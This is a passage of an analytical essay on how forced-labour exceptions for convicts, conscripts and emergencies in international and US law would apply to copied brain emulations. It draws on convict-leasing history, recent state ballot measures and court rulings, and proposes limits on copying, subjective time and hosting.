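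A state facing foreign competition would point to the closing words of the Convention's emergency exception and say that poverty endangers the well-being of the population. This argument fails under the Committee's reading, because competition from abroad builds up over years and a government can respond by hiring people. The Committee has already objected to laws in Turkey and Côte d'Ivoire that allowed compulsory labour for economic reasons. Convention No. 105's ban on forced labour for economic development would also apply, even in the United States.

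A sudden financial collapse would be closer to a real emergency. If the payment system failed and shops could not buy food, a state might compel a few engineers to repair the system. Once people could buy food again, the state would have to let the engineers go, even if the economy remained weak for a decade.

### A long war

War is a harder case because the Convention's emergency exception names it. Ukraine, which declared martial law in February 2022, is a current example. Its constitution excludes work done under martial-law legislation from the definition of forced labour, and its martial-law statute lets officials require able-bodied people to do defence work and deal with wartime disasters. Repairing a power station after a missile strike fits the exception well. But the statute also lets officials assign people to "socially useful" work, which could include much that is less urgent.

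A war doesn't suspend the Convention. In *Forced labour imposed on workers in an occupied territory*, Muskat-Gorska (2023), who works for the International Trade Union Confederation, points out that the Committee found Japan had breached the Convention during the Second World War by conscripting many thousands of people from Korea, China and elsewhere to work in its factories.

An invading army might also capture a data centre with emulated people running in it. Muskat-Gorska asks whether an aggressor could rely on the war exception in territory it occupies, and finds no guidance from the ILO. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 does limit the work an occupier may demand, and it requires the occupier to pay civilians and follow the working conditions set by the occupied country's own law. She notes that this gives workers little protection if the local law was already poor. If a country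 had never limited how fast an employer could run an emulation, its emulated citizens would have no local speed limit to invoke against an occupier.

Even a lawful wartime order should last only as long as the danger that justifies it. Legislatures often try to ensure this by making emergency powers expire unless renewed. But if a power expires after six months, an emulation running at twenty times human speed would serve what he experiences as ten years before anyone voted on whether he was still needed.

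## Could the exceptions be scaled up to very many copies?

None of the exceptions limits the number of people a state may compel. They describe kinds of work, which can involve any number of workers, and the armies of the two world wars included millions of conscripts. The law does limit the purpose of the work and how long it lasts. Each worker must also be personally liable to do it, through a conviction, a call-up or an emergency order.

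The transitional rules of Convention No. 29, which no longer apply, let a government take at most a quarter of the able-bodied men living in a place for forced labour at any one time. The limit never covered convicts, conscripts or emergency workers. If a similar rule applied to emulations, a state could raise its quota by making more of them. But it would have to run three idle copies for every one it put to work, and the expense might discourage it.

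Without a legal limit, the number of copies forced to work would depend largely on what a government stood to gain. The best evidence on this comes from the southern United States after 1865, where states found that they could make money from convict labour.

### Convicts for hire

Georgia's only penitentiary burned in November 1864. In 1868 the state began leasing its prisoners to private companies, according to Muller (2018), in *Freedom and Convict Leasing in the Postbellum South*. The companies paid for the prisoners' labour and upkeep, so the state earned money and avoided the expense of a prison. By 1880 more than 90 per cent of the convicts were Black. Contracts ran for one to twenty years and gave companies complete control over prisoners' lives, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *The New South and the New Slavery*. One of the companies that leased prisoners was the coal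 company of Joseph E. Brown, a former governor.

Legislatures made it easy to convict people. Many southern states passed Black Codes soon after the war to control newly freed people. *From Plantations to Prisons* (Rubio-Ramos, 2022) describes vagrancy laws under which a man without written proof of a job could go to prison. In 1875 Georgia passed a "pig law" that made stealing a hog a felony unless the jury recommended mercy. Muller found the case of Monday Haines, who received twelve years for stealing four hogs and was still making bricks for a private company nine years later.

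Some southerners had expected this. *Slavery Under the Thirteenth Amendment* quotes a white Georgian who told a journalist in 1865 that legislators "can establish any system of crimes and punishments they please". In Maryland in 1866, a court convicted Harriet Purdy of stealing a pair of boots, and Elijah Rockhold paid $34 for a year of her labour. The money went to the sheriff and the county.

Officials often had a financial stake too. Rubio-Ramos notes that many states paid sheriffs and court officers for each arrest and conviction, and that the sheriff of one cotton county in Mississippi received $24,350.70 in 1929. Federal labour officials estimated that a convict's labour cost 19 per cent as much as a free worker's.

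Leased convicts died at very high rates. *Slavery Under the Thirteenth Amendment* reports that in Alabama a fifth of them died in the first year of the system and 35 per cent in the second. On one South Carolina railroad, 45 per cent of the convicts died over three years in the late 1870s. Mississippi mostly kept white convicts inside the prison and leased out Black ones, of whom 17 per cent died in 1882. In 1883 a southerner explained the economics to a conference on charities, saying that before the war an owner could afford a doctor for a good slave. "But these convicts: we don't own 'em. One dies, get another."

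Leasing was never as large as slavery. Enslaved people made up 44 per cent of Georgia's population in 1860, while leased convicts made up less than 0.1 per cent in 1880. According to Rubio-Ramos, 45,277 of the country's 64,349 prisoners were working as convict labourers in 1886, under leasing and all other systems. Schwarz, in *The Spawn of Slavery*, questions the usual account that leasing was planned as a replacement for slavery. The constitutional exception may not have been essential. Constitutional Accountability Center's *The War Over the 13th Amendment and Modern Day Slavery* reports the historian Patrick Rael's view that white supremacists had much stronger legal tools and would have built the same regime without the exception. The literary scholar Dennis Childs answers that the exception gave them their legal cover.

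In the early twentieth century the southern states stopped leasing out convicts, but most kept making them work. Cars needed better roads, so states used chain gangs to build them. This also relieved other men of the few days of unpaid road work they had owed each year, a duty the Supreme Court upheld in *Butler*. A chain gang working for a county on a public road would have complied with Convention No. 29's ban on private hiring.

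### Did demand for labour raise convictions?

If states convicted people to get their labour, convictions should have risen when labour was scarce. Economists and sociologists have tested this, and their results conflict.

Georgia's 1880 prison report lists the county that sent each convict, and Muller linked more than 96 per cent of those convicts to their census records. Black men were more likely to enter the system for property crimes in urban counties and in counties where Black people owned more land. This is evidence against the view that leasing simply replaced slavery, because the cotton belt should then have sent the most men. The risk was over 25 per cent higher in counties at the 90th percentile of population density than in those at the 10th, and over 50 per cent higher in counties at the 90th percentile of the value of Black landholdings than in those at the 10th. Muller found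 no such pattern for white men, or for homicide, which officials had less discretion to ignore.

Muller's explanation is that planters protected their own workers. A planter lost any farmhand who was convicted and sent to a mine or brickworks, so planters overlooked petty thefts or paid the fine. They had little reason to use the lease against men they needed in the fields.

The boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, provided another test. It spread across Georgia between 1915 and 1920, cutting the demand for farm workers county by county. Muller and Schrage (2021) found in *The Political Economy of Incarceration in the Cotton South, 1910–1925* that its arrival raised Black prison admissions for property crime by more than a third. Some people who had lost their work may have stolen to survive, and planters no longer had much reason to keep them out of prison. By then planters could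 not hire state prisoners. They relied instead on the threat of prison, paying a man's fine and making him work off the debt, as Ed Rivers's employers did in *Reynolds*.

Rubio-Ramos reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She studied about a thousand counties in the eleven former Confederate states and found that those with more slavery in 1860 later imprisoned more Black people, with no comparable effect for whites. Arrests of Black Georgians rose just before the cotton harvest in counties suited to cotton. Black incarceration fell where the boll weevil or new farm machinery reduced the need for workers. The size of her main effect is uncertain, because the figure in her abstract is at least ten times larger than the one in her introduction.

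Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Rubio-Ramos counts prisoners where the census found them, so a county with a large prison camp has a high rate even if courts elsewhere convicted the men in it. Muller and Schrage use the county of conviction, which is better evidence of what courts were doing. Rubio-Ramos's result on arrests before the harvest doesn't have this problem, and it conflicts with theirs less than it seems to. Counties hired out vagrants and petty offenders to local farmers, so a planter who wanted cotton pickers could gain from those arrests, though he gained nothing when the state sent his worker to a mine.

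The main question, then, is whether the people who influence prosecutions also get the labour. In colonial Nigeria, one government did both. Archibong and Obikili (2023) digitised 65 years of prison records for *Prison Labor* and found that prison labour made up a significant share of the colonial regime's spending on public works, and that incarceration rose when the economy did well. After independence, when prison labour no longer mattered much to public finances, the relationship reversed. NBER's *Exploitation of Prison Labor in Colonial Nigeria* describes courts working with police and prison officials to supply more prisoners when workers were scarce.

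A state that ran emulated convicts for its own ministries would resemble colonial Nigeria more than Georgia in 1880, because it would control the prosecutors and keep what the convicts produced. Colonial officials needed many convictions to get many workers, but if a court let the state copy a convict, it would need only one conviction of the right person. The state would be tempted to prosecute an exceptionally good engineer for something most people get away with, and then to oppose her release.

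Copying would also remove the protection that Muller found in the cotton belt. Planters there resisted losing a farmhand because they would have to do without his work, but a company that employs an emulated engineer could give the state a copy and keep its engineer at work.

### How many people do states compel today?

The ILO and two partner organisations estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, and that states were imposing it on 3.9 million of them. The 3.9 million includes people subjected to abuses of prison labour and conscription, but not people whose work an exception properly covers.

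Good estimates of how many American prisoners work are old. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Economic Consequences of the U.S. Convict Labor System* puts the number at nearly 1.4 million in 2005. The federal government's prison company, UNICOR, is much smaller. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, it employed 10,998 prisoners in September 2019 and 9,452 a year later, and it earned nearly $21 million in 2019. That is about $1,900 per prisoner, too little to give the government much reason to convict more people. Governments probably save more from prisoners' cooking, cleaning and firefighting than they earn from the furniture prisoners make.

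Some of the demand for prison goods comes from procurement mandates, which legally require public bodies to buy from prison industries. Murphy (2026) calls for their repeal as part of dismantling the link between incarceration and profit. A similar mandate for software would give a prison holding many emulated programmers a guaranteed customer.

### What held the numbers down

States that profited from convicts still had to find them, keep them alive and stop them from running away. The table shows how copying would affect each limit. The right-hand column is based on reasoning rather than evidence, since nobody has tried copying emulated people.

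| Limit on biological prisoners | What copying would change |
|---|---|
| Police had to find and arrest each worker | One file would be enough, if the law allowed copying |
| Someone had to house and feed them | Hardware and electricity replace this cost, and hardware usually gets cheaper |
| Guards had to prevent escapes | An isolated computer needs few guards, though a copy might still escape over a network |
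| A dead worker had to be replaced | The operator can restart a saved file |
| Prisoners could strike | The operator can pause the strikers or restore them, but copies who think alike may all refuse at once |
| Deaths and beatings caused scandals | Suffering on a server is easy to hide |
| Free workers and rival firms objected | Competition from the copies could be much worse, so this limit may get stronger |

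Prisoners could strike even under convict leasing. Ehsan's *Convict Leasing in the South* reports that in July 1886, 109 men in Brown's Dade County mines barricaded themselves in their quarters and demanded better food and the dismissal of a cruel overseer. An operator could end a strike by 109 emulated prisoners in a moment by reloading them from the day before. But if the conditions stayed the same, the reloaded copies might well strike again the next day, and every other copy of the same men might join them.

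Opposition from free workers looks like the most durable limit. *Economic Consequences of the U.S. Convict Labor System*, Michael Poyker's study of American prisons and convict camps from 1886 to 1940, found that cheap prison-made goods raised unemployment and lowered wages, particularly for women, in counties with competing industries. A government selling the work of 100,000 copied programmers would do the same to programmers everywhere, who could use their votes to oppose it. But they might demand only a ban on selling the software the copies write, which would still let the government use the copies for its own work.

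### What would a copy earn for the state?

Mass copying would pay only if a copy's work were worth more than the copy costs to run. Suppose, for illustration, that the work is worth $60 an hour and that each of the large chips Zanichelli and colleagues mention rents for $3 an hour. At the low end of the range given earlier, holding one mind in memory takes 4,500 of those chips, so a copy would cost $13,500 an hour to run, and no state would compel anyone to work at that loss.

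If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the copy would cost $13.50 an hour, or $118,260 for a full year. Whether the state profited would then depend on how it treated him, because he needs hardware while he sleeps as well as while he works.

| How the state uses one copy for a year | Hours worked | Value of output | Surplus at $13.50 an hour | Surplus at $1.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
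| Office hours, with nights, weekends and holidays off | 2,000 | $120,000 | $1,740 | $108,174 |
| Sixteen hours a day, every day | 5,840 | $350,400 | $232,140 | $338,574 |
| Restored to a rested state every eight hours, so that he always works | 8,760 | $525,600 | $407,340 | $513,774 |

At $13.50 an hour, a state that gave its copies ordinary office hours would barely break even. If it kept resetting them instead, it would make over $400,000 a year from each, or about $40 billion from 100,000 copies. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's makers also roll her back because running her while she sleeps costs money and produces nothing.

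The calculation leaves out the cost of supervision and of hosting the copies after their service ends. At $13.50 an hour, running a copy for one year after release would use up 68 years of the surplus from office hours. A law that guaranteed released copies a place to run would therefore remove any profit from treating them decently, and a government that wanted the money would have a strong motive to delete them. At $1.35 an hour that motive is much weaker, because even the copy with weekends off earns the state a good deal.

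The calculation also assumes that the work stays worth $60 an hour however many copies do it, which it almost certainly would not.

### Would a state need to enslave anyone?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks competition would push the price of emulated labour down to the cost of running it. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, describes his scenario. Researchers scan perhaps a thousand very productive people, and employers copy the most useful emulations, or "ems", billions of times. Because anyone can cheaply add another copy, most ems earn only enough to pay for energy and rented hardware. Many exist for a couple of subjective hours, finish a task and end.

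Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, expected much worse. Hanson called Caplan's claims incredible and responded with a review of the literature on slavery. Caplan replied in July 2016 that "a large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves". He argued that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not either. He also expected the humans who controlled the copying to act in their own interest and choose docile people to copy. Caplan thinks the only selfish reason to treat human workers well is that employers can't tell how hard someone could work if pushed. With emulations, an owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see what they achieved and hold every other copy to that standard.

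When Hanson tried to restate Caplan's position, Caplan agreed that slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers earn their employers, because free workers can threaten to quit. He expected people to treat emulations worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. Caplan considers this a great outcome for humans because he doubts that emulations would be conscious, but if they can feel, the outcome he predicts would be a catastrophe.

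The best objection came from a reader, Peter McCluskey, who argued that Caplan's owner knows what a copy can do only if the tasks stay much the same. An owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would be checking on them every three or four of their years. Another reader, John Hare, had employed a man on work release from prison who could not risk disagreeing with him, and who became more productive once he was free. One case is weak evidence, but the problem is familiar. The lease system put convicts to work on products like coal and cotton, which are easy to weigh. It is much harder to know whether a frightened programmer has written the best program he could. An owner could test programs automatically, though, and replace any copy who fell behind, so the objection weakens Caplan's argument without defeating it.

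Whether a state would gain from compelling emulations to work depends on their wages. If Hanson is right and free emulations work for the cost of their hardware, compulsion would save almost nothing, and a government could hire as many as it liked. It would save more if emulated labour were still expensive. That could easily happen in a country that gave emulations a right to refuse copying, because skilled workers would stay scarce and their pay high. If the state could bring an engineer within an exception, it would be the only employer able to copy her without her consent. The exceptions would therefore be more valuable to a government whose laws protected emulations well against private employers.

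### When does a compelled workforce become slavery?

The ICCPR and the ECHR ban slavery and servitude without exception, which limits what a state can do to convicts, conscripts and emergency workers. No court has applied this limit to mass copying, so the rest of this section argues how it would apply.

A government lawyer would first argue that the number of copies doesn't matter, because slavery is a relation between one person and whoever controls him. The millionth conscript in an army is no more a slave than the first. In *Siliadin* the European Court of Human Rights looked for a genuine right of legal ownership, and a state that paid its copies, released them on a fixed date and never sold them would claim no such right.

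The copies' lawyer would answer that this state creates people as well as forcing them to work. One reason Woodward-Burns gave for why northern convicts were not slaves was that nobody could claim their children. A convict's labour ended with him. If the state can copy a convict and put each copy to work from its first moment because of his status, that status becomes close to hereditary, like American slavery, which passed from mother to child.

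She could also use the history of leasing to argue against requiring legal ownership. The man who said "we don't own 'em" was right about that, and he was explaining why convicts died faster than slaves. A court that asked only who held title would have found nothing wrong with leasing, even though it was deadlier. Under the 1926 definition, the test is whether someone *exercises* powers of ownership, which a person can do without title. In *Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia* (2010), the European Court itself described human trafficking as based on such powers, because traffickers treat people as commodities.

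Her argument is stronger where the state resets, lends out and deletes its copies. In the table, these practices also make mass copying most profitable. So if courts enforced the ban on slavery, it would remove most of the incentive to copy people on a large scale, as long as computing is expensive.

Cheap computing makes the legal question harder. If computing costs $1.35 an hour, a government could give each copy weekends off, decent pay and a home afterwards, and might still gain more than it spent. Its only remaining power of ownership would be the power to create as many workers as it wanted. When the state copies someone against his will, that power alone should be enough to make this slavery, since the closest precedent for deciding how many people should exist for their usefulness is a slave owner who breeds slaves. But a court could reasonably say that a wrong done in making someone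 doesn't settle what his condition is afterwards, and that a copy who is paid and about to go home doesn't look much like a slave.

Servitude might be easier to prove than slavery, because it doesn't require ownership. It would depend on whether the copy has any real prospect of changing his situation. A copy with a fixed term and somewhere to go afterwards has that prospect, but one whom the prison resets every night starts his sentence again each morning, and nothing he does that day can improve the next.

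### The weaker American ceiling

In the United States, this protection has a gap for convicts. Even if a court agreed that mass copying was slavery, the state could argue that the punishment clause permits slavery too. That argument would fail under Armstrong's narrower reading, but courts haven't settled the point.

Courts have also been slow to call prison conditions slavery. In *Holt v. Sarver* (1970), which the Constitutional Accountability Center describes, prisoners challenged conditions at Cummins Farm, a 16,500-acre plantation run by the state of Arkansas. They worked ten hours a day, six days a week, without pay, and some had no shoes. The farm brought in well over $1 million a year. Prisoners who needed money could sell their blood for $5 a week. Judge J. Smith Henley held that this was not slavery because the state "does not claim to own the bodies of its prisoners". He thought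 it was plainly involuntary servitude, but that the exception allowed it.

A prison that claimed to own an emulated convict's file would find it harder to rely on Henley's reasoning, since the file is the closest thing the convict has to a body. The prison could avoid this problem by claiming only custody. The prisoners at Cummins did win under the Eighth Amendment, because Henley found the conditions cruel and unusual. A copied convict would probably have to win on the same ground, or by showing that no court had convicted *him*.

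Conscripts and emergency workers have more legal protection than convicts. The punishment clause doesn't apply to them, and the cases that allow drafts and compulsory road work concern duties citizens owe the state, which the Supreme Court distinguished from slavery. If the army's treatment of its copies amounted to slavery, the Thirteenth Amendment would forbid it. An American government that wanted a very large compelled workforce would therefore have a legal reason to prefer convicts to soldiers.

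The United States ratified the ICCPR, including its absolute ban on slavery, in 1992. It declared at the time that the treaty's main articles were not self-executing, so a prisoner generally can't enforce them in an American court unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

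## How could the exceptions be narrowed, and what has narrowing achieved?

The federal Constitution allows forced labour as punishment for crime, but a state's constitution may still forbid it. Since 2018, voters in eight states have removed the punishment exception from their constitutions. So far this has changed very little in those states' prisons, so deleting the exceptions everywhere may not be the best way to protect emulations.

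### Ten ballots

*No Exceptions* (Davidson, 2025) follows the campaign state by state. Rhode Island banned slavery without exception in 1843, though its statutes still require prisons to keep inmates at labour. Colorado voters narrowly rejected a similar change in 2016, a result that news reports blamed on confusing ballot language, and approved one in 2018.

| State | Year | Result | What the new text said |
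|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2018 | 66% in favour | Deleted the exception |
| Nebraska | 2020 | 68% in favour | Deleted the exception |
| Utah | 2020 | 81% in favour | Banned both slavery and servitude, but not in "the otherwise lawful administration of the criminal justice system" |
| Alabama | 2022 | 76% in favour, in a package with other changes | Deleted the exception |
| Oregon | 2022 | 56% in favour | Banned both, but let courts order treatment, education or community service |
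| Tennessee | 2022 | 80% in favour | Banned both, and added that convicted inmates may still work |
| Vermont | 2022 | 89% in favour | Banned slavery and indentured servitude "in any form" |
| Louisiana | 2022 | Defeated | Would have added words like Utah's |
| Nevada | 2024 | 61% in favour | Deleted the exception |
| California | 2024 | 53% against | Would have stopped prisons from disciplining anyone who refused work |

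A Utah statute already made prison work voluntary, although the state's wording appears to leave a large loophole. In Louisiana, similar wording led the amendment's sponsor, Edmund Jordan, to ask voters to reject it. The state's existing text bans slavery outright and exempts only involuntary servitude, so opponents feared that the new wording would allow slavery again.

California's legislature dropped an earlier version of the 2024 measure in 2022, after the state's finance department warned that paying prisoners the minimum wage could cost about $1.5 billion a year. Legislators then arranged for prison regulators to set the pay, and the estimate fell to tens of millions. The 2024 measure lost even though nobody funded a campaign against it. It was the only one of the ten that specified exactly what prisons could no longer do. Nevada voters approved a vaguer text on the same day, though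 one defeat doesn't prove that voters dislike clear rules.

### What changed in Colorado's prisons

Covert (2026), in *Judge Orders Colorado to Stop Throwing Prisoners in Solitary*, reports that forced labour under threat of severe punishment continued in the states that changed their constitutions. For most of these states, the claim is based largely on advocates' accounts, but in Colorado a court has examined the evidence.

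In October 2025 Judge Sarah Wallace heard a class action on behalf of everyone in Colorado's state prisons, about 18,000 people. The Denver District Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) record that the corrections department neither reviewed nor changed its policies after the vote. Between December 2018 and May 2023 the department held 1,072 disciplinary hearings for failure to work.

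The department argued that judges sentence people to prison rather than to work, so its work requirement was never a punishment for crime. It said that any penalty for refusing to work punished the refusal, not the crime. Wallace replied that this view would put no limit on what a prison could do to someone who refused. The argument also undermines the department's position before 2018, because the old exception covered only punishment for crime and so would never have covered this work.

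Officials also repeatedly told the court that failing to work could not be punished with solitary confinement. In practice, they could impose it by adding a second charge. In June 2020, Nadia Reed finished her kitchen shift and refused an order to stay longer. Two other prisoners refused at the same time, so officers charged her with creating a disruption as well as failing to work. For fourteen days, she spent at least twenty-three hours a day in a cell.

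Wallace ruled in February 2026 that this was involuntary servitude. She ordered the department not to isolate anyone for refusing work, or threaten to, if the isolation exceeded twenty-two hours a day and lasted more than two days (three over a weekend). She also banned the double charges. In April she clarified in *Order Re* (Wallace 2026) that prisons may add a charge if the prisoner did more than refuse to work.

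Colorado's prisons kept milder penalties, such as the loss of visits, phone calls or time off a sentence. Wallace held that these are not enough on their own to make work involuntary servitude, although she counted them as part of the pressure on prisoners. A later release date may be the most effective threat a prison has against someone who wants to go home.

A two-day limit would give an emulated prisoner little protection. If the prison ran him at a thousand times ordinary speed, he would experience two calendar days as about five and a half years.

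### The opposite answer in Alabama

Alabama's voters removed their state's exception in November 2022. In January 2023, after a prison strike, Governor Kay Ivey signed an order that let prisons take time credits away from people who did not work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stanley v. Ivey*. Several prisoners sued. The Marshall Project (2024) reported that the state described the work as "communal tasks", which is close to the "minor communal services" that Convention No. 29 exempts.

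Fridy (2025), writing for a unanimous Alabama Court of Civil Appeals in *Stanley v. Ivey*, rejected their claim. He and Wallace both used the definition from *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court said that involuntary servitude means forcing someone to work by using or threatening physical restraint, physical injury or legal coercion. Fridy held that solitary confinement does not qualify because it is not a new conviction with an additional sentence. He also wrote that none of the alleged punishments involved physical acts, but he did not explain how guards could put someone in solitary confinement without a physical act. Wallace's reading is better, because locking a person alone in a cell is physical restraint in the ordinary sense.

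A court that followed Fridy might also be unmoved by a threat to pause an emulated prisoner or cut him off from everyone he knows, since neither requires anyone to touch him.

### Why new wording changed so little

Deleting the exception left judges to decide what counts as involuntary servitude. Davidson points out that the older case law on forced labour developed alongside the exception, so it is a poor guide to a constitution without one. Colorado's voters had also received mixed messages. The measure said that the state should not compel anyone to work but also praised prison work programmes, and the official voter booklet suggested that the change might be redundant. In 2022, a Colorado appeals court relied on that booklet when it rejected a prisoner's claim about low pay and lost privileges.

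Prisons had little reason to check whether they were complying with the ban. About four-fifths of American prison labour keeps the prisons running, so a department that took the ban seriously might have had to hire cooks and cleaners. That left prisoners to enforce the ban by suing. Several lost early cases because they sued in the wrong court or under the wrong law. Even the class action, which had lawyers, took four years to reach judgment.

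A state amendment can't free anyone in a federal prison, but a federal one could. The Office of Senator Jeff Merkley (2020) described a proposal to strike the punishment clause from the Thirteenth Amendment. Its sponsors reintroduced it in June 2021 (Office of Congresswoman Nikema Williams, *Congressman Nikema Williams and Senator Jeff Merkley Introduce Abolition Amendment*, 2021) and in June 2023 (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Generations of Injustice Must Come to an End*, 2023). The amendment would need the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the clause remains in force. Even if the amendment were ratified, courts would probably keep using the *Kozminski* definition, and an emulated prisoner could still lose as the Alabama prisoners did.

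### Limits on copying

Colorado's experience suggests that a rule against copying should specify the forbidden act, because otherwise a prison or army will decide for itself what the rule means. No legislature has passed such rules for emulations, so the rules discussed here, and the ways around them, are hypothetical.

The most important rule would forbid any public authority to copy a person who is serving a sentence, a term of conscription or an emergency order. Without it, a government could use any of the three exceptions to turn one compelled worker into thousands. A government could try to evade the rule by copying the programmer a week before his call-up, or by buying an old file of him from a hosting company. The ban would therefore have to cover running any saved state of him, whenever it was made. His consent should not lift the ban while he is under compulsion, since a prison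 that can restart him could do so and ask again until he says yes.

This rule would make hosting somewhat less reliable. A host could no longer run a prisoner on two machines at once in case one failed, because the second copy might be a second person. The prison could keep a stored backup for use after a crash, but it might falsely report crashes as an excuse to use it, so an outside inspector should have to approve each restoration.

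Under a second rule, one conviction or draft notice would bind only one running copy. If the state broke the first rule, the extra copies would owe it no work. But a prison could run one copy for eight hours, stop him and start a fresh one from that morning's file, so that only one was ever running. To prevent this, the conviction should bind only one continuous life, so that a replacement would owe no work.

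Legislators would have to exclude copies that a prisoner makes to escape, although a prison that wanted more workers might then deliberately make escape easy. They would also need to limit how many people from the same scan the army may call up at once, because it could still call up each existing copy separately.

### Limits on time

A third rule would cap every term in both calendar and subjective time, for conscripts and emergency workers as well as prisoners, so that running them faster could not lengthen their service. A prison would most likely try to evade the cap by resetting a prisoner and claiming that the days he has forgotten don't count. The law should therefore count every hour he runs, whether or not he remembers it. A five-year term would then end after at most 43,830 hours of running, including any evenings the prison had erased from his memory.

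The cap would cause the most trouble in a disaster. If a government could compel emergency work for at most ten days as the worker experiences them, an emulated engineer running at twenty times ordinary speed would reach the limit in twelve hours, perhaps while floodwater was still rising. The state would then have to slow him down, find someone else or ask for volunteers. This drawback seems acceptable, since the state could copy a volunteer who agreed to be copied.

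Emergency powers should also expire automatically, so that a government can't keep people at work by neglecting to declare the emergency over. If the law allowed thirty subjective days between reviews, an emulation running at twenty times ordinary speed would need a review every 36 hours. A legislature might not be able to meet that often during a flood, but a duty judge could do the reviews. A necessary order might lapse if the judge couldn't be reached.

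A government could let its emergency powers expire and declare a new emergency the next morning. Counting each person's emergency service over a year would make redeclaring less useful. The law must also say where an emulation will run after his order expires, or the state could meet the deadline by switching him off.

### Limits on who runs the machines

A ban on private hosting would prevent a modern version of convict leasing, in which a company controls the machine the prisoner runs on and profits from his work. It would go further than Convention No. 29, which probably allows a company to supply hardware if prison officers remain in charge. A state could respond by setting up its own company, or by keeping the prisoner and selling what he makes. Colorado earned more than $6 million in 2020 from sales to around 100 private companies, according to WYSU (2023). The ban would need to cover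 the sale of his output too.

One drawback is that the government would have to build its own data centres. Another is the loss of outside scrutiny, because a private host might notice 10,000 unexplained copies, whereas a state that runs every machine also holds all the evidence.

Outside inspection is the most important of these safeguards, because nobody can enforce the others without knowing which emulations have been run. The inspector would need a log of every start, stop, copy, restoration and change of speed. Such records can be useful for checking official claims. In Colorado, officials denied that solitary confinement was a penalty for failing to work, but one man's disciplinary record listed his sanction for failing to work as "Eight days RH", meaning restrictive housing.

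A state might keep a log that shows no violations while running more copies on an unlogged machine. Inspectors could compare the log with the building's electricity use, although the state could disguise the extra use as other computing. Inspectors should also be able to speak to the emulations in private. Davidson describes a proposed New York law that would put former prisoners on a board overseeing prison labour. A similar board for emulations could include released copies, who would know what to look for.

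Inspection would cost money and reduce secrecy. An army would object to outsiders reading its logs in wartime, and using inspectors with security clearance would only partly solve this. The emulations also have a claim to privacy. An inspector needs to know when and how fast a prisoner was run, but should not read his thoughts.

### Can competition protect an emulation from the state?

Inspectors can neglect their work, and governments can appoint inspectors who will. Chomanski (2022) takes this problem seriously in *Sims and Vulnerability*. He counts one person as vulnerable to another if she needs something that only the other can provide and may withhold at will. An emulation is vulnerable in this way to whoever controls her hardware. He argues that she becomes less vulnerable as the number of independent providers grows.

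He illustrates the danger with a genie who offers to bring a frozen embryo to life. A man called Balthasar would hold a device that could alter the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept the offer if everyone were perfectly just, but clearly should not if everyone were a sadist. In the real world, whether he should accept depends on what restrains him, and the people meant to restrain him are imperfect too.

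Chomanski applies this to several proposals for protecting emulations. If their creators had to be licensed, interest groups might gain control of the licensing. He finds little evidence that child protection services or research ethics boards, two possible models, work well. Sandberg proposed strict privacy, encryption and a legal right for emulations to own their hardware. Chomanski answers that ordinary, self-interested people would still have to enforce those protections.

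He would rather rely on competition. Emulations could earn money, hire one of several competing protection agencies and leave any that served them badly. They could also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well. He presents this as a sketch with many details missing.

The idea is attractive for free emulations but fits convicts and conscripts badly. An unpaid prisoner has no money to spend on protection. He can't move to another host or another country, because being compelled means losing those choices. An agency that helped him leave would be helping him escape from prison, and the government he needed protection from could shut it down.

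Parts of the scheme might still help. Someone could pay a foreign agency years in advance to check on him and sue if he disappeared. Free choice of citizenship could let emulations leave a country before it drafted them, if the country opened its border. For emulated animals, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages, though he admits that this would give those outsiders a financial interest in abuse. The idea would suit compelled workers even better because, unlike animals, they could tell the court what had happened to them.

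Colorado's experience partly supports his suspicion of central authority, because the corrections department was left to judge its own compliance and found no need for changes. But another branch of the state government overruled the department after a nonprofit law firm brought the case. Dividing power within a state therefore seems more useful to prisoners than competition between protectors they can't reach. It would have done little for prisoners in colonial Nigeria, where the courts helped to supply the labour.

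### The case for keeping the exceptions

A country under attack may not get enough volunteers. If it exempted emulations from the draft, its biological citizens would have to take all the risks of defending their emulated neighbours. That is a good argument for calling up an emulated person once, at ordinary speed and for the ordinary term. It doesn't justify calling up a thousand copies of that person, because nobody else has to serve a thousand times.

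The exception for disasters is even easier to defend. A town that could not order people to work on the levee might flood, and most of us would accept a few days of compulsory work to prevent that. Towns would keep this power even with limits on copying emulated people and on how long they could be made to work.

Supporters of compulsory prison work say that it teaches skills and good habits. Some prisoners value their work. Davidson quotes Adam Azevedo, who fought wildfires as a prisoner in California, saying that it gave him "a sense of value for myself". But work can have that effect without the threat of punishment. Brian Fischer, a former head of New York's prison system, testified in Denver that using penalties to make people work was counterproductive for rehabilitation. The Office of Senator Jeff Merkley says that work programmes could continue under the federal amendment, "but not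 without consent". According to Covert, advocates in Colorado want the same thing.

The objection that somebody has to cook and clean is harder to answer. If too few prisoners volunteer, the state must offer better pay or hire outsiders, and taxpayers may resent the bill. Emulated prisoners don't need cooks or cleaners, so the only remaining cost is the hardware. The state can reasonably worry about that cost, but it chose to imprison the accountant. It could offer him paid work that he is free to refuse.
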